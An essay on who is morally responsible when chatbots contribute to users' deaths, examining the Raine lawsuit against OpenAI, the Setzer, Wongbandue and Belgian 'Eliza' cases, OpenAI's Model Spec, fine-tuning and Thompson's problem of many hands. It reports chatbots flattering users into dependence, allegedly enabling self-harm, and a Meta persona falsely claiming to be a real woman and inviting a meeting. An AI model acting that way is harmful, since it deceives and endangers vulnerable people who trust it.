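# Who is morally responsible when a language model contributes to a user's death

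## What does it mean to be morally responsible for a death that a chatbot contributed to?

Since 2023, families in several countries have linked a relative's death to long exchanges with a chatbot, a program that uses a language model to answer messages in fluent prose. A language model learns to produce text from a very large body of human writing. Many people influence what a chatbot writes to a user. When a user dies, relatives, companies and onlookers disagree about which of those people, if any, are morally responsible.

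Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025. He had begun using OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, for schoolwork in September 2024 and had come to confide in it. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, are suing OpenAI, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and employees and investors they have not yet identified. They allege in their *First Amended Complaint* that Adam's death was "the predictable result of deliberate design choices". Their lawyer, Jay Edelson, told Fortune (2025) that the case would test whether OpenAI and Altman had rushed a dangerous version of ChatGPT to market.

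OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company, in its court filing, points to suicidal thoughts that Adam had described as going back several years before he used the chatbot, and states that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. This argument treats illness as the main cause. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine's ChatGPT Rule Violations* reports that the company also lists "misuse" and "unauthorized use" among the possible causes, which shifts responsibility to Adam's own conduct. The company's lawyers also question how far anyone can attribute the death to a "cause", which would leave nobody responsible.

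### Causing a death and being responsible for it

Some of these verdicts can be true together. An illness can help cause a death but cannot sensibly be blamed for it, so identifying the illness as a cause leaves open whether a person is also to blame. People, too, can help cause a death without being morally responsible for it. Suppose a technician at a data centre replaces a failed part one evening, and the repair keeps a chatbot running through the night in which a user dies. The last conversation would not have taken place without the technician, but nobody would blame the technician for the death. To be morally responsible, a person must not only have helped cause the death but also be a fitting target of blame or be bound to answer for what happened.

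People tend not to separate causing a harm from being to blame for it. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), when a person set a harmless goal and an AI system pursued it by illegal means, participants rated the AI higher than the person on both cause and blame. When the person and the AI made the same decision or performed the same action, participants assigned more of both to the person. If they had judged cause only by what led to what, they should have rated identical actions similarly. Their views about who ought to answer for the harm probably influenced their judgements about who caused it. Readers can make the same mistake with OpenAI's statement that the death was "not caused by ChatGPT", and take it to mean that no one at OpenAI did wrong.

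Legal liability is a separate question from blame. The Raines' suit includes claims of strict product liability, under which a manufacturer can owe damages for a defective product without any proof of carelessness. OpenAI has argued in court filings that ChatGPT is a service, which would take it outside product liability law, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). That classification may affect whether OpenAI owes a great deal of money, but it has no bearing on whether someone at the company behaved badly. An engineer who notices that a new model flatters users in despair, and keeps quiet to avoid an argument before the launch, has done something blameworthy even if no court could find her liable.

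Responsibility for a past death can mean being to blame, being answerable or owing amends. To blame someone is to hold the death against them, as a grieving parent might, or as the person might in guilt. To be answerable is to owe an explanation. OpenAI could owe the Raines an explanation of why its chatbot kept talking with their son, even if that explanation cleared everyone of blame. Making amends means apologizing, compensating or repairing, and a blameless person sometimes owes this. A careful driver who hits a child running into the road has done nothing wrong, but we would think it strange if she treated the matter as no concern of hers. A team that built a chatbot's memory feature with all reasonable care might be in a similar position towards the family of a user who died.

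All of this is backward-looking responsibility, which concerns what has already happened. Forward-looking responsibility is a duty to see to it that something does or does not happen. Suppose an AI lab puts a manager in charge of testing how its chatbot answers users who mention suicide. She has that duty from her first day, before anything has gone wrong. If she skips the tests and a user dies, her neglect of the duty becomes a ground for blaming her. A successor hired after the death bears no blame for it but takes on the full duty to prevent another. The Raines are asking the court to address both kinds of responsibility, with damages for their son's death and an order requiring safeguards for minors and other vulnerable users.

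### The conditions for blame

Philosophers since Aristotle have tied blame to what a person knew and could control. The usual list has four conditions. The person must have helped cause the harm, by acting or failing to act. They must have known of the risk or been culpably ignorant of it, as when someone deliberately avoids finding out. They must have had enough control to do otherwise. Their conduct must also have been at fault, for example through malice, recklessness, carelessness or a broken duty.

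Suppose a mechanic works on a car's brakes and the driver later dies in a crash. If the mechanic carelessly left a bolt loose, but the crash happened because another car ran a red light and the brakes played no part, he is not to blame for the death. If the brakes failed because of a flaw inside a new part that no ordinary inspection would have revealed, his ignorance excuses him, though it would not if he had thrown away the manufacturer's recall notice unread. If he found the fault but had a stroke before he could tell anyone, and a colleague handed over the keys, he knew about the danger but could do nothing to prevent the death. Finally, suppose the driver has to get an injured child to hospital and there is no other car, so the mechanic makes a rough repair and gives a clear warning. If the brakes fail on the way, he contributed to the death, knew the risk and could have refused, but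 he is not at fault because the risk was worth taking.

The same conditions help determine which people involved with a chatbot are responsible. A contractor who gathered web pages for training contributed something, but could hardly have foreseen a particular conversation years later. A reviewer who reads alarming messages without the authority to act on them has knowledge but no control.

Voinea, Register and colleagues (2026), in *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users*, use a shorter list of conditions, based on foreseeability and control. They argue that everyone has a duty of care to avoid acts and omissions that a reasonably prudent person could foresee would contribute to harm, and that people who breach it are open to moral blame whether or not they are legally liable. They compare the chatbot company to a novelist. After Goethe published *The Sorrows of Young Werther* in 1774, there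 were reports of more suicides among young men, but Goethe could not watch his readers or change the copies they owned. A chatbot company can monitor conversations and change the program after release. Voinea and her co-authors therefore place more responsibility on the company than on the novelist, even though the company, unlike the novelist, did not choose the particular words.

Moral responsibility for a death depends heavily on what a person has to foresee. Nobody at a company could have predicted that a given boy would die in a given month, but Voinea and colleagues think it is enough to foresee the category of harm, for instance that some users will form strong one-sided attachments to a chatbot designed to seem caring. People judge ordinary risks in the same way. A builder who leaves a trench uncovered can be at fault without knowing who will fall in. But the standard is demanding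 for a product with hundreds of millions of users, because almost any kind of harm is foreseeable for somebody. Responsibility then depends mostly on fault, meaning whether the company took reasonable precautions against what it could foresee. Voinea and colleagues likewise conclude that companies should take reasonable steps within their capacity, not remove every risk. They also treat a company as a single prudent agent, which assumes an answer to the disputed question of whether a company, as distinct from the people in it, can be blamed.

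*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) studies how mock jurors divide fault among a victim, a user and the company that deployed an AI system. It lists another set of factors, which are whether each party helped cause the harm, whether it did so intentionally, and whether it could have prevented the harm with reasonable effort. Intention is a stricter test than fault. The Raines allege that OpenAI's executives knew the product would endanger minors without safeguards and launched it anyway. If that is true, it supports blaming the executives even if they did not wish to harm anyone.

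### How companies build a chatbot

These conditions apply to particular people doing particular jobs, and a chatbot is built in stages, often by different people. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, a model learns to predict the next fragment of text across a vast collection of writing. It picks up grammar and facts, and also the many ways people write about despair. The model can then continue almost any text, but it has no consistent manner until it is fine-tuned. In fine-tuning, staff and contractors write sample answers, people or other programs rate the model's attempts, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer that was rated highly. Because people often rate agreement and praise highly, this stage can produce sycophancy, a tendency to agree with and flatter the user.

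The lab also writes a behaviour policy, a set of rules for how its model should respond; OpenAI calls its own the Model Spec. Staff can use the policy to guide the ratings and to draft standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. Here the lab decides, for example, whether the chatbot should refuse to discuss suicide or keep talking and suggest sources of help. Separate programs called classifiers score messages for signs of risk, such as talk of self-harm. Someone has to decide whether a high score displays a crisis line, ends the conversation, sends it to a human reviewer, or does nothing. The product team adds features such as memory of earlier chats, a persona with a name, or an age limit, and executives choose the launch date. Sometimes a different company, the deployer, runs the chatbot using a lab's model and makes many of these later choices.

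The word "makers" covers everyone on the company side, from the people who gather data to the executives. None of them writes the reply that a user reads. The model generates it from its training, its instructions and the user's messages, and quite possibly no employee ever sees it. Because many people each contribute a little, it is difficult to hold any one of them responsible, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. If the death seemed to call for blame but no one met the conditions for it, there would be a responsibility gap.

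### What "contributed to" claims

The chatbot's role differs from case to case. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after growing attached to a Character.AI chatbot, and his mother sued Character.AI and Google. Thongbue Wongbandue, 76, died in March 2025 of injuries from a fall on his way to meet "Big sis Billie", a Meta chatbot persona he believed was a real woman. A 19-year-old American died of an overdose in May 2025 after asking ChatGPT that night about the drugs he was using. A woman with epilepsy died in 2026. Her parents allege in a lawsuit that ChatGPT had drawn up a schedule for coming off the medicine that controlled her seizures (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

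The claim that a death was the user's own choice applies at least partly to a suicide, but very little to the death of a man who was hurrying to catch a train to visit someone who did not exist.

In ordinary speech, saying that a chatbot "caused" a death suggests that it was the main factor, or that the person would otherwise be alive. Saying that it "contributed to" the death means only that the exchanges were one of the things that made a difference, perhaps by deepening the person's isolation or giving false reassurance. A long history of suicidal thoughts counts against the stronger claim but is compatible with the weaker one, because a bad reply may matter most to someone already at risk. Even the weaker claim needs more evidence than the fact that a death followed a conversation. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, so some would die by suicide after confiding in one even if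 chatbots had no effect on anybody. The content of the conversation, and how the person's behaviour changed as it went on, can be stronger evidence.

Most of what the public knows about these conversations comes from complaints that no court has tested. In October 2026 eight state attorneys general and several private plaintiffs filed new suits against OpenAI within a week. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that the states share counsel and that large passages of their complaints are identical, so the eight filings are not eight fully independent investigations. A San Francisco court is hearing a group of the families' cases together. Whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible was still undecided there on December 1, 2026, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*.

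Each side also chooses which parts of the chats to make public. OpenAI objects in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the Raines' original complaint quoted selected portions of Adam's chats that need more context. The company first gave the transcripts to the court under seal, and the family later chose to keep only part of them sealed.

The claims in a complaint also vary in how well they are supported. The Raines vouch from personal knowledge only for their own acts and experiences. They plead everything else "upon information and belief", which means they believe it but cannot vouch for it first-hand. The transcripts can confirm or refute a quotation from the chats, but not an allegation about what an executive knew in the week before a launch. The case for blaming any particular person rests largely on allegations of the latter kind.

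## Whose decisions shape what a chatbot says to a person in crisis?

When Adam Raine confided in ChatGPT, it was running on GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released on May 13, 2024. By then OpenAI's staff and contractors had chosen the model's training data, rated its answers and written rules on how it should respond to talk of suicide. Others had decided what it would remember about users and when to release it. Raine's parents describe most of these decisions in their *First Amended Complaint*. OpenAI has published several of the documents they rely on, including successive versions of the Model Spec. These documents support the parents' reading in some places and contradict it in others.

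### Training data

OpenAI trained GPT-4o on material dating up to October 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), a report on the model's risks and tests, says that much of this material came from standard machine learning datasets and web crawls (automated collection of public pages). Partner companies supplied archives and paywalled content. OpenAI then used classifiers to remove harmful material. The card lists child sexual abuse material, hateful content, violence and information about weapons of mass destruction, but does not list self-harm. The list may be incomplete, so OpenAI may have removed some material about suicide too, but there is no sign that anyone made a considered decision about it.

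The engineers and researchers who assembled the data could have filtered out pages that give practical information about suicide, leaving the model with less of it to pass on. A crude filter would also have removed clinical writing and first-person accounts of despair, which can help a model learn to recognize when someone is in trouble. OpenAI holds that filtering cannot deal with harms that depend on context, and that most effective safety work happens after pretraining. That view suits a company that wants as much data as it can get, but it is plausible. A paragraph about the risks of a medicine is useful to a nurse and may be dangerous to someone else, and nothing in the paragraph shows who will ask for it.

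The people who gathered the training data therefore helped give GPT-4o the ability to discuss suicide fluently, but they had very little influence over whether it would do so with a 16-year-old, or in what tone.

### Fine-tuning

OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) describes building a chatbot as more like training a dog than like ordinary programming. Human reviewers rate possible answers to sample messages, following guidelines from OpenAI, and at that time they met the company's staff every week to discuss difficult points. Nobody can foresee every message, so the guidelines cover only a few categories, and the model has to generalize from the ratings to messages that no reviewer has seen. A reviewer who gave a high mark to a warm, affirming reply may have slightly changed, with no way of knowing it, how GPT-4o later answered Adam.

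Staff researchers have far more influence than any one reviewer, because they decide what the training rewards and how much each kind of feedback counts. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow their makers' published rules, describes how OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model excessively sycophantic, although the Model Spec prohibits sycophancy. OpenAI attributed this partly to changes meant to make better use of user feedback, so it could have happened without anyone at the company wanting a flattering model.

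The Raines allege that OpenAI deliberately engineered GPT-4o to flatter users so that they would trust it and keep talking. They quote the company's admission that the model had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". That admission was about the April update, which OpenAI released about two weeks after Adam died, so the update cannot explain his conversations. Earlier versions of GPT-4o may well have had the same fault to a lesser degree. The update is better evidence of how easily a choice about training rewards can override a written rule.

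OpenAI could have asked clinicians to rate the answers to people in distress, or given less weight to whether users liked an answer. It could also have had reviewers judge whole conversations, because a series of individually kind replies might look much worse when read together. Fine-tuning directly affects what a chatbot writes to someone in crisis, but even the people doing it find its effects hard to predict.

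### The rules on suicide

The Raines put most weight on OpenAI's behaviour policy, though the policy texts support only part of their account. They say OpenAI required ChatGPT to refuse any discussion of suicide from July 2022 until May 8, 2024, when it dropped the rule because it wanted to keep users engaged. They allege that OpenAI weakened its rules again on February 12, 2025, two months before Adam's death.

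OpenAI wrote the 2022 guidelines for its reviewers. Under them, the chatbot was supposed to refuse requests for inappropriate content, which included any content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm, with an answer such as "I can't answer that". Fortune (2023) also described the guidelines as telling ChatGPT to decline such requests. The rule covers a user who asks how to hurt himself. It is much less clear that it covers a user who writes that life feels meaningless and asks for nothing, so the Raines' phrase "any discussion of suicide" is broader than the guidelines' wording. OpenAI had also published only the part of its guidelines on political and controversial topics, so reviewers may have had other instructions about suicide.

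OpenAI (2024) published the first draft of the Model Spec five days before releasing GPT-4o. In the draft's most important sentence on mental health, which the Raines quote accurately, OpenAI wrote that the model "should not change or quit the conversation". OpenAI ranked this instruction below its ban on encouraging or enabling self-harm. Staying in the conversation was a default that users and the companies building on the model could override. The ban was a rule that neither could override, and OpenAI illustrated it with a refusal to a user who asks about methods. The Raines call the two instructions an "unresolvable contradiction", but a model can obey both by refusing the request and continuing to talk with the person.

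The Raines also blame the hurried launch for a ban on asking users what they mean. They allege that GPT-4o had to refuse suicide requests while "being forbidden from determining" whether a request was about suicide. In the May 2024 draft, however, OpenAI tells the model to ask clarifying questions when a request is markedly unclear. The ban comes from a section on illicit behaviour in the February 2025 version, where OpenAI forbids the model to question users about their intent in order to decide whether to refuse. The hurried launch cannot have produced this ban, because OpenAI published it nine months later.

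It is also unclear how much the May draft affected the model that OpenAI released that month. In *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), OpenAI says it intends the draft as guidance for the researchers and trainers who do the fine-tuning. The draft states that OpenAI had "not yet used" it in that form, although parts were based on older training documents. So publishing it did not reprogram ChatGPT, contrary to the Raines' claim. It could have influenced the updates that OpenAI made over the following months, when Adam was a user. Reviewers may also have been following the instruction to keep talking well before May 2024. The older training documents would show whether they were, but OpenAI has not published them in full.

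In the revised Spec, OpenAI (2025) sets out a list of "disallowed content" that covers sexual content involving minors, information hazards, sensitive personal data, erotica and gore. The Raines are right that self-harm is not on it. They infer that OpenAI no longer prohibited such content and merely asked the model to "try" to prevent harm. But the same document has a separate section headed "Do not encourage self-harm", with the highest level of authority. It repeats that the model "must not encourage or enable self-harm", gives a longer sample refusal than before, and adds that the model should always advise a user in imminent danger to seek immediate help. The May draft had put its ban under information hazards. OpenAI moved the ban to a new heading and kept it in force. (The Raines themselves date the end of the old refusal rule to May 2024 in one passage and to February 2025 in another.)

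They also allege that OpenAI programmed GPT-4o to ignore what Adam had already revealed and to assume innocent intent each time. This is nearly the opposite of OpenAI's written guidance from February 2025, in which the company told the model to interpret instructions in light of context, including the user's history where available.

The Raines' reading is strongest on the instruction to stay, where "should not change or quit the conversation" became "never" in February 2025. OpenAI's sample answers also support their reading. Both versions include a user who says that he might kill himself, and in both OpenAI marks as wrong a reply in which the chatbot explains that it is not a therapist, encourages him to find one and names a helpline. OpenAI had evidently considered a brisk referral and decided against it. In September 2025 a group of clinicians publicly urged OpenAI to adopt something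 very close to the rejected reply, in which ChatGPT would say that it is not human and cannot give the support the person needs, and would direct them to someone they trust or to a crisis line.

One reason for that decision is that someone who has just admitted to wanting to die may take a curt referral as a rejection, and may not ask for help again. OpenAI tells the model not to be dismissive, though it doesn't say why, and its preferred answers do give crisis numbers. But the instruction has no end point. The sample answers on suicide respond to a single message and don't cover a user who has been returning to the subject for months. A chatbot that must never quit the conversation can keep recommending help while also serving as a substitute for it, for as long as the user keeps writing.

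OpenAI could have set a limit, for instance by telling the model to begin handing the person over to a human after repeated signs of danger. It could also have written separate rules for minors, and it later adopted principles for users under 18 that call for extra care with subjects including suicide and secrets about unsafe behaviour. It also made the Spec more explicit that the model should support users' real-world relationships and notice indirect signs of suicide risk.

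OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) reports that dozens of employees have contributed text to the company's rules for its models, that many more from departments such as research, product, legal and communications have commented, and that a broad group approves the final version. The group may have been smaller in 2024. OpenAI also acknowledges there that a model's training can lag behind the rules or accidentally teach behaviour that breaks them.

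If the Raines quote the transcripts accurately, some of GPT-4o's replies violated the ban on enabling self-harm that appears in both versions of OpenAI's rules. That shifts some of the attention from the people who wrote the policy to those who trained and tested the model. The Raines point out that Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to more than 300 by April, after the February revision. But the February text includes a warning that OpenAI's models did not yet fully reflect it, so its publication date is weak evidence of when GPT-4o's behaviour changed. Worsening illness could also explain the rise in chats.

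### Memory and a humanlike manner

The Raines allege that OpenAI turned on ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats by default and that Adam left the setting on. They claim that over months GPT-4o built up a detailed profile of his beliefs and feelings, and that its replies drew on this profile to make it seem like a confidant who understood him better than anyone else.

Product managers and designers typically make such decisions, but more people shape the chatbot's manner. GPT-4o wrote "I understand" and "I'm here for you", and the Raines regard such phrases as a device for making users dependent. Some of that sympathy was written policy, since OpenAI's sample answers to suicidal users include phrases such as "I'm here to listen". The rest came from fine-tuning. OpenAI had noticed the effect on users by August 2024, when the system card, according to *OpenAI safety researchers warn of GPT-4o's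 emotional impact*, described early users whose language suggested they were forming a connection with the model.

OpenAI could have left memory off by default or made it unavailable to minors. It could also have used memory as a safeguard, because the details that made the chatbot seem close to Adam also recorded how he was getting worse. OpenAI has since taken a step in this direction by letting signs of danger in one conversation affect ChatGPT's answers in another.

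The product team can also have a program block a reply or interrupt a conversation, whatever the model would have written. The Raines complain that OpenAI did this for copyrighted material but not for suicide. OpenAI did build filters that detect and block music in GPT-4o's spoken output, so it knew how to stop a reply automatically. But recognizing a song is much easier than judging whether a teenager is in danger, and a program that wrongly cuts people off can also do harm. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI announced plans to make it easier for users in crisis to reach emergency services and experts, which it could have chosen to do earlier.

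These features affected Adam's conversations directly and constantly. It is harder to establish how much difference they made, because a lonely teenager might have grown attached even to a chatbot that kept no memory of earlier conversations.

### The launch date, executives and investors

The Raines allege that Sam Altman learned in spring 2024 that Google would present a new model on May 14, and moved up the release of GPT-4o from later in the year to May 13. They claim that the new date compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week and that Altman overruled staff who wanted more time.

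OpenAI says that part of the testing was done by more than 100 outside "red teamers", people who try to make a model misbehave so that its makers can fix it. They worked on GPT-4o from early March to late June 2024, and self-harm was among the subjects they tested. Their work began two months before the launch and continued for six weeks after it, partly because much of it concerned a voice feature. OpenAI's account and the Raines' can both be true. The employees whom the Raines quote on the squeezed schedule belonged to or were discussing OpenAI's preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks, so an extra month for that team might have taught OpenAI nothing about how GPT-4o responds to a boy in despair.

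OpenAI might have learned more by scoring GPT-4o on longer conversations before the launch, which was the available alternative closest to how Adam used ChatGPT. Some of the red teamers had held longer conversations in 2024, so OpenAI did not rely entirely on isolated messages. But the Raines infer from a report OpenAI published in August 2025 that the company had originally scored GPT-4o on isolated messages, and that the model handled requests for self-harm instructions correctly every time. When OpenAI later tested the same model in conversations of several exchanges, its score fell to 73.5 percent.

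Delay alone would probably not have protected him. He began using ChatGPT four months after the launch and died seven months after that. If OpenAI had released the same model in the autumn, he could still have used it. Whether the launch date matters to his case depends on what OpenAI would have done with the extra time. After the launch, the company's leaders could still alter GPT-4o, restrict it to adults or withdraw it.

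Executives also influence every other stage, because they decide how many people work on safety, whether longer conversations count as success, and who may stop a launch. The Raines hold Altman personally responsible for design and safety policy as well as for the launch date. Their claim against investors is weaker. They allege that up to ten investors pressed OpenAI to release GPT-4o early, knowing that this would cut short its testing, but they had not identified any of them when they filed the complaint. They say OpenAI's valuation rose from $86 billion to $300 billion in under a year. A shareholder who only hoped for that growth had almost no influence on any reply that Adam read, and so would bear far less responsibility than one who demanded a launch knowing that the tests were unfinished.

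The table shows the whole chain of decisions. The entries on motives, the launch and investors are based on the Raines' allegations, and OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death.

| Stage | What people decided | Who decided | What else they could have chosen | How directly it bore on Adam's conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data and pretraining | To train on web crawls and partners' material, with filters for some harmful content | Data engineers and researchers | Filtering practical information about suicide | Indirectly: it gave the model knowledge and fluency |
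| Fine-tuning | Which answers to reward, and how much users' approval should count | Researchers, with reviewers supplying ratings | Clinicians as reviewers; ratings of whole conversations | Directly, with effects that were hard to predict |
| Behaviour policy | To refuse help with self-harm but stay in the conversation | Dozens of staff from many departments | Quick referral to a crisis line; handover to a person; separate rules for minors | Directly, where training followed the text |
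| Memory and manner | To turn memory on by default and give the chatbot a sympathetic voice | Product managers and designers; also researchers and policy writers | Memory off for minors; memory used to detect danger | Directly, throughout his use |
| Launch date | To release on May 13, 2024, allegedly earlier than planned | Altman and other executives | A later date, with scored tests of long conversations | Indirectly, through testing that OpenAI might have done |
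| Company priorities | Allegedly, to put growth ahead of safety | Executives; allegedly also investors | Giving safety staff the power to delay a launch | Remotely, but through every other stage |

### When the work is divided differently

OpenAI did nearly all of this work itself. In a 2023 Belgian case, two organizations split it. A man in his thirties, whom the newspaper *La Libre* called Pierre, had become extremely anxious about climate change. He died by suicide after about six weeks of conversations with "Eliza", a chatbot on the Chai app. The research group EleutherAI had pretrained the underlying model, GPT-J, and released it for anyone to download and modify. Chai Research, the small company behind the app, had fine-tuned it for companionship.

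Thomas Rianlan, a co-founder of Chai Research, told Vice that it would be inaccurate to blame EleutherAI's model, GPT-J, because Chai had done the work of making the chatbot "more emotional, fun and engaging." EleutherAI had warned that nobody should deploy GPT-J without further training, supervision or moderation. It could have chosen not to release the model, but once others had downloaded it, EleutherAI could not see or change what Eliza wrote, while Chai could.

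Character.AI trains its own models but leaves much of the character-writing to its users. A user gives a character a name, a greeting and a description of how it should behave, and other people can then talk to it. Sewell Setzer had grown attached to a chatbot based on Daenerys Targaryen, a character from the television series *Game of Thrones*. Unlike the Raine case, his involves an amateur who, probably for fun, decided what sort of person the chatbot would imitate without knowing anything about who would use it. Character.AI has also pointed out that Sewell edited some of the character's replies himself.

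Even so, the amateur who wrote the character had limited control and could not add a crisis line. Character.AI determined how the model played any role, whether a fictional lover would break character when a user mentioned suicide, and whether a 14-year-old could have a romantic conversation.

Google's role is disputed. Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, developed chatbots at Google before leaving to start the company. Sewell's mother, Megan Garcia, alleged that Google had contributed money, staff and technology. Google replied that the companies were separate and that it had no role in designing or managing Character.AI's models. In August 2024, Google rehired both founders and paid to license Character.AI's technology. That deal could not have affected Sewell's conversations because he had died six months earlier, but earlier help with computing or research might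 have. If Google gave such help, its role would be roughly similar to EleutherAI's in the Belgian case, as a contributor to what the model could do.

Meta, like OpenAI, controlled every step in making its chatbot, including "Big sis Billie", the persona that Thongbue Wongbandue was trying to meet. It had introduced an earlier version of the character with Kendall Jenner in 2023. Wongbandue had cognitive difficulties after a stroke, and Reuters reported in August 2025 that the chatbot repeatedly told him it was a real woman and gave him an address in New York.

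Reuters also obtained Meta's internal rules for its chatbots, a document of more than 200 pages. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved it. The rules allowed chatbots to talk romantically with users, even children, and did not forbid them to claim to be real people or to propose a meeting. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and removed the passages on romantic talk with children after Reuters asked about them. It declined to comment on Wongbandue's death.

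In the Raine case, OpenAI's rules prohibited the worst of what GPT-4o allegedly wrote, whereas the messages that led Wongbandue out of his house appear to have been within Meta's rules. The people who approved Meta's rules were therefore more directly connected to his death than the people who wrote the Model Spec were to Adam's, even if some of the approvers had read the document quickly and never thought about a confused man of 76. Current and former employees told Reuters that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. If he did, his complaints may have affected what the approvers were willing to forbid.

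### How quickly each decision can change

In all four cases, pretraining supplied a general ability to converse, including about death and love. How the chatbot responded to a person in crisis depended mostly on fine-tuning, the written rules, the persona and the product around the model. Pretraining also mattered, since a model can detect veiled despair only if it has learned enough about how people express it. But Chai's staff chose to build Eliza on GPT-J, which could have supported a cautious chatbot equally well.

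Some of these stages also take longer to change than others. Pretraining takes months and a lot of money, so a lab will rarely repeat it to fix one fault. A company can return to an older fine-tuned version within days, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the sycophantic update of April 2025. Teaching a model a new habit and checking that it lasts through long conversations takes longer. Written rules are easy to edit, but a model that has already learned from the old text will not change until someone retrains it or gives it new standing instructions. OpenAI usually writes its Spec up to three months ahead of what its models do.

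A company can change a chatbot's standing instructions, memory settings, age limits and automatic crisis messages within days, because none of these changes requires a new model. A quick change may not be adequate. Chai added a crisis message soon after its founders heard about Pierre, but Vice's reporters then tried the app and still got dangerous answers. Still, the speed of these changes affects who had a chance to help. The people who gathered GPT-4o's training data had finished before Adam Raine first used ChatGPT for his homework, while anyone at OpenAI with authority over the chatbot's settings could have changed them on any day of the seven months that followed.

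## If many people each contributed a little, is any of them to blame?

Almost everyone who shaped GPT-4o can truthfully say that their own part was small. Government officials often say the same about a policy that went wrong. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), and he thought that the two usual solutions distorted the idea of responsibility.

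One answer is to blame the head of the organization, though in a large organization the head has only imperfect control over the staff, and blaming the head can protect everyone else. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, points out that a leader who publicly "takes responsibility" usually suffers little for it, at least in politics, and that the search for other responsible people often ends there. If a chief executive took full responsibility for a user's death, people might stop asking who had switched on the chatbot's memory for teenagers.

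The other solution is to blame the organization as a whole, or everyone in it equally. If everyone is equally to blame, an engineer who spent months arguing against a launch is as guilty as the manager who overruled her. In *Designing Responsibility* (2017), Thompson accepts that a court may fine an organization and that the public may condemn it, whether or not an organization can be morally to blame. He objects to stopping there, because individual members will still suffer many of the consequences and will have to carry out any reforms.

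Thompson prefers to judge people individually, by the standards we use outside organizations. He holds officials responsible for an outcome if something they did or failed to do was a cause of it, and if they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. A person counts as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without them. According to Dobel's *Personal Responsibility and Public Integrity* (1988), Thompson calls this test "deliberately weak". When a language model contributes to a death, a great many people meet the test, including the technician who kept the data centre running. To pick out the important causes, Thompson considers what we could expect of each person in their post. An oil executive may have done less to cause a spill than the workers on the rig, but if he neglected his duty, he may still be one of its main causes.

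People who pushed a policy bear more responsibility for it than people who fought it, and those with more knowledge or power bear more than those with less. They also keep this responsibility when they change jobs. Dobel recounts Thompson's example of Abe Beame, who became mayor of New York shortly before the city's fiscal crisis of the 1970s. Thompson blames Beame for accounting practices that had led to the crisis, because Beame had earlier been the city's budget director and controller, but not for the measures he had to take as mayor. A researcher who trained a model to flatter users would likewise remain responsible for doing so after leaving for a rival company.

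### Five excuses

Thompson defends his approach by examining officials' excuses. Suppose a user has died after months of conversation with a chatbot, and three people at the lab are asked about it. One of the raters who score the model's answers gave high marks to warm and affirming replies. A policy writer drafted the rule that the chatbot should never end a conversation about suicide. A product manager turned on memory for all users, including teenagers.

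The rater could say that if she hadn't done the work, someone else would have. This is probably true, since the lab could have replaced her within a day. Thompson replies that her replacement could say the same, and so could the next one, which would leave nobody responsible. He therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary in the absence of any other sufficient act. He is more sympathetic to people who stay in a post to prevent something worse. Wikisum's *Thompson*, a set of student notes on the 1980 article, mentions his example of Kurt Gerstein, an SS officer who stayed on for that reason. The policy writer could offer a similar defence if her likely successor wanted weaker rules and she had used her position to strengthen them.

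The policy writer can say with some justice that she only advised, since other people approved her draft. In *The Responsibility of Advisers*, Thompson (2004) denies that any single fact about advisers, such as their role or their place in the chain of causes, is enough to clear them. Her influence over the approvers matters more. If they signed whatever she sent them, their approval did little to reduce her responsibility. If she knew that the model behaved badly in long conversations and left this out of her memo, she may be more to blame than they are. The rater's scores are also advice in a sense, but nobody acts on any single score. The product manager can't use this excuse, because she made the decision herself.

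All three probably meant well. The policy writer may have worried that a suicidal person would feel abandoned if the chatbot ended the conversation. Good intentions rule out malice, but people can also be at fault through carelessness, and Thompson also rejects intention as the sole test of an adviser's responsibility. The policy writer's motive would count for more if it had led her to consult clinicians and weigh the danger of endless conversation against the danger of a brusque referral. She might then have taken a reasonable risk that turned out badly. The product manager may have wanted to make the chatbot more useful, but that does not show that she considered teenagers.

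Thompson accepts "I did not know" as an excuse unless the ignorance was deliberate or negligent. Like Voinea and her co-authors, he does not require people to foresee the particular case. An executive, for example, should expect safety to suffer when staff have strong incentives to finish quickly. The rater has a very good excuse, because she saw one reply at a time and had no way to learn what months of such replies might do to someone. The same excuse would be a poor one for a product manager at OpenAI after August 2024, when the company reported that some early users seemed to be forming a connection with GPT-4o.

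Officials who say they had no choice usually mean that they disliked the available options. Thompson compares them to Aristotle's sea captain, who must throw his cargo overboard or lose the ship. The captain does choose, and we judge him by the alternatives he had. A product manager who could not move the launch date might still have been able to leave memory off for minors, or at least object in writing. The policy writer could have proposed a point at which the chatbot should hand the user over to a person. A rater whose supervisors check her scores against written guidelines can do very little, unless the lab gives her some way to report a disturbing reply.

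So the product manager has a weak defence, and the policy writer's depends on what she knew and how closely others examined her draft. The rater has a good defence because she did not know that the replies she was rewarding were dangerous, and she lacked power. If she had known, and could safely have objected, she would not have been excused just because her contribution was small.

### Responsibility that is hard to find or absent

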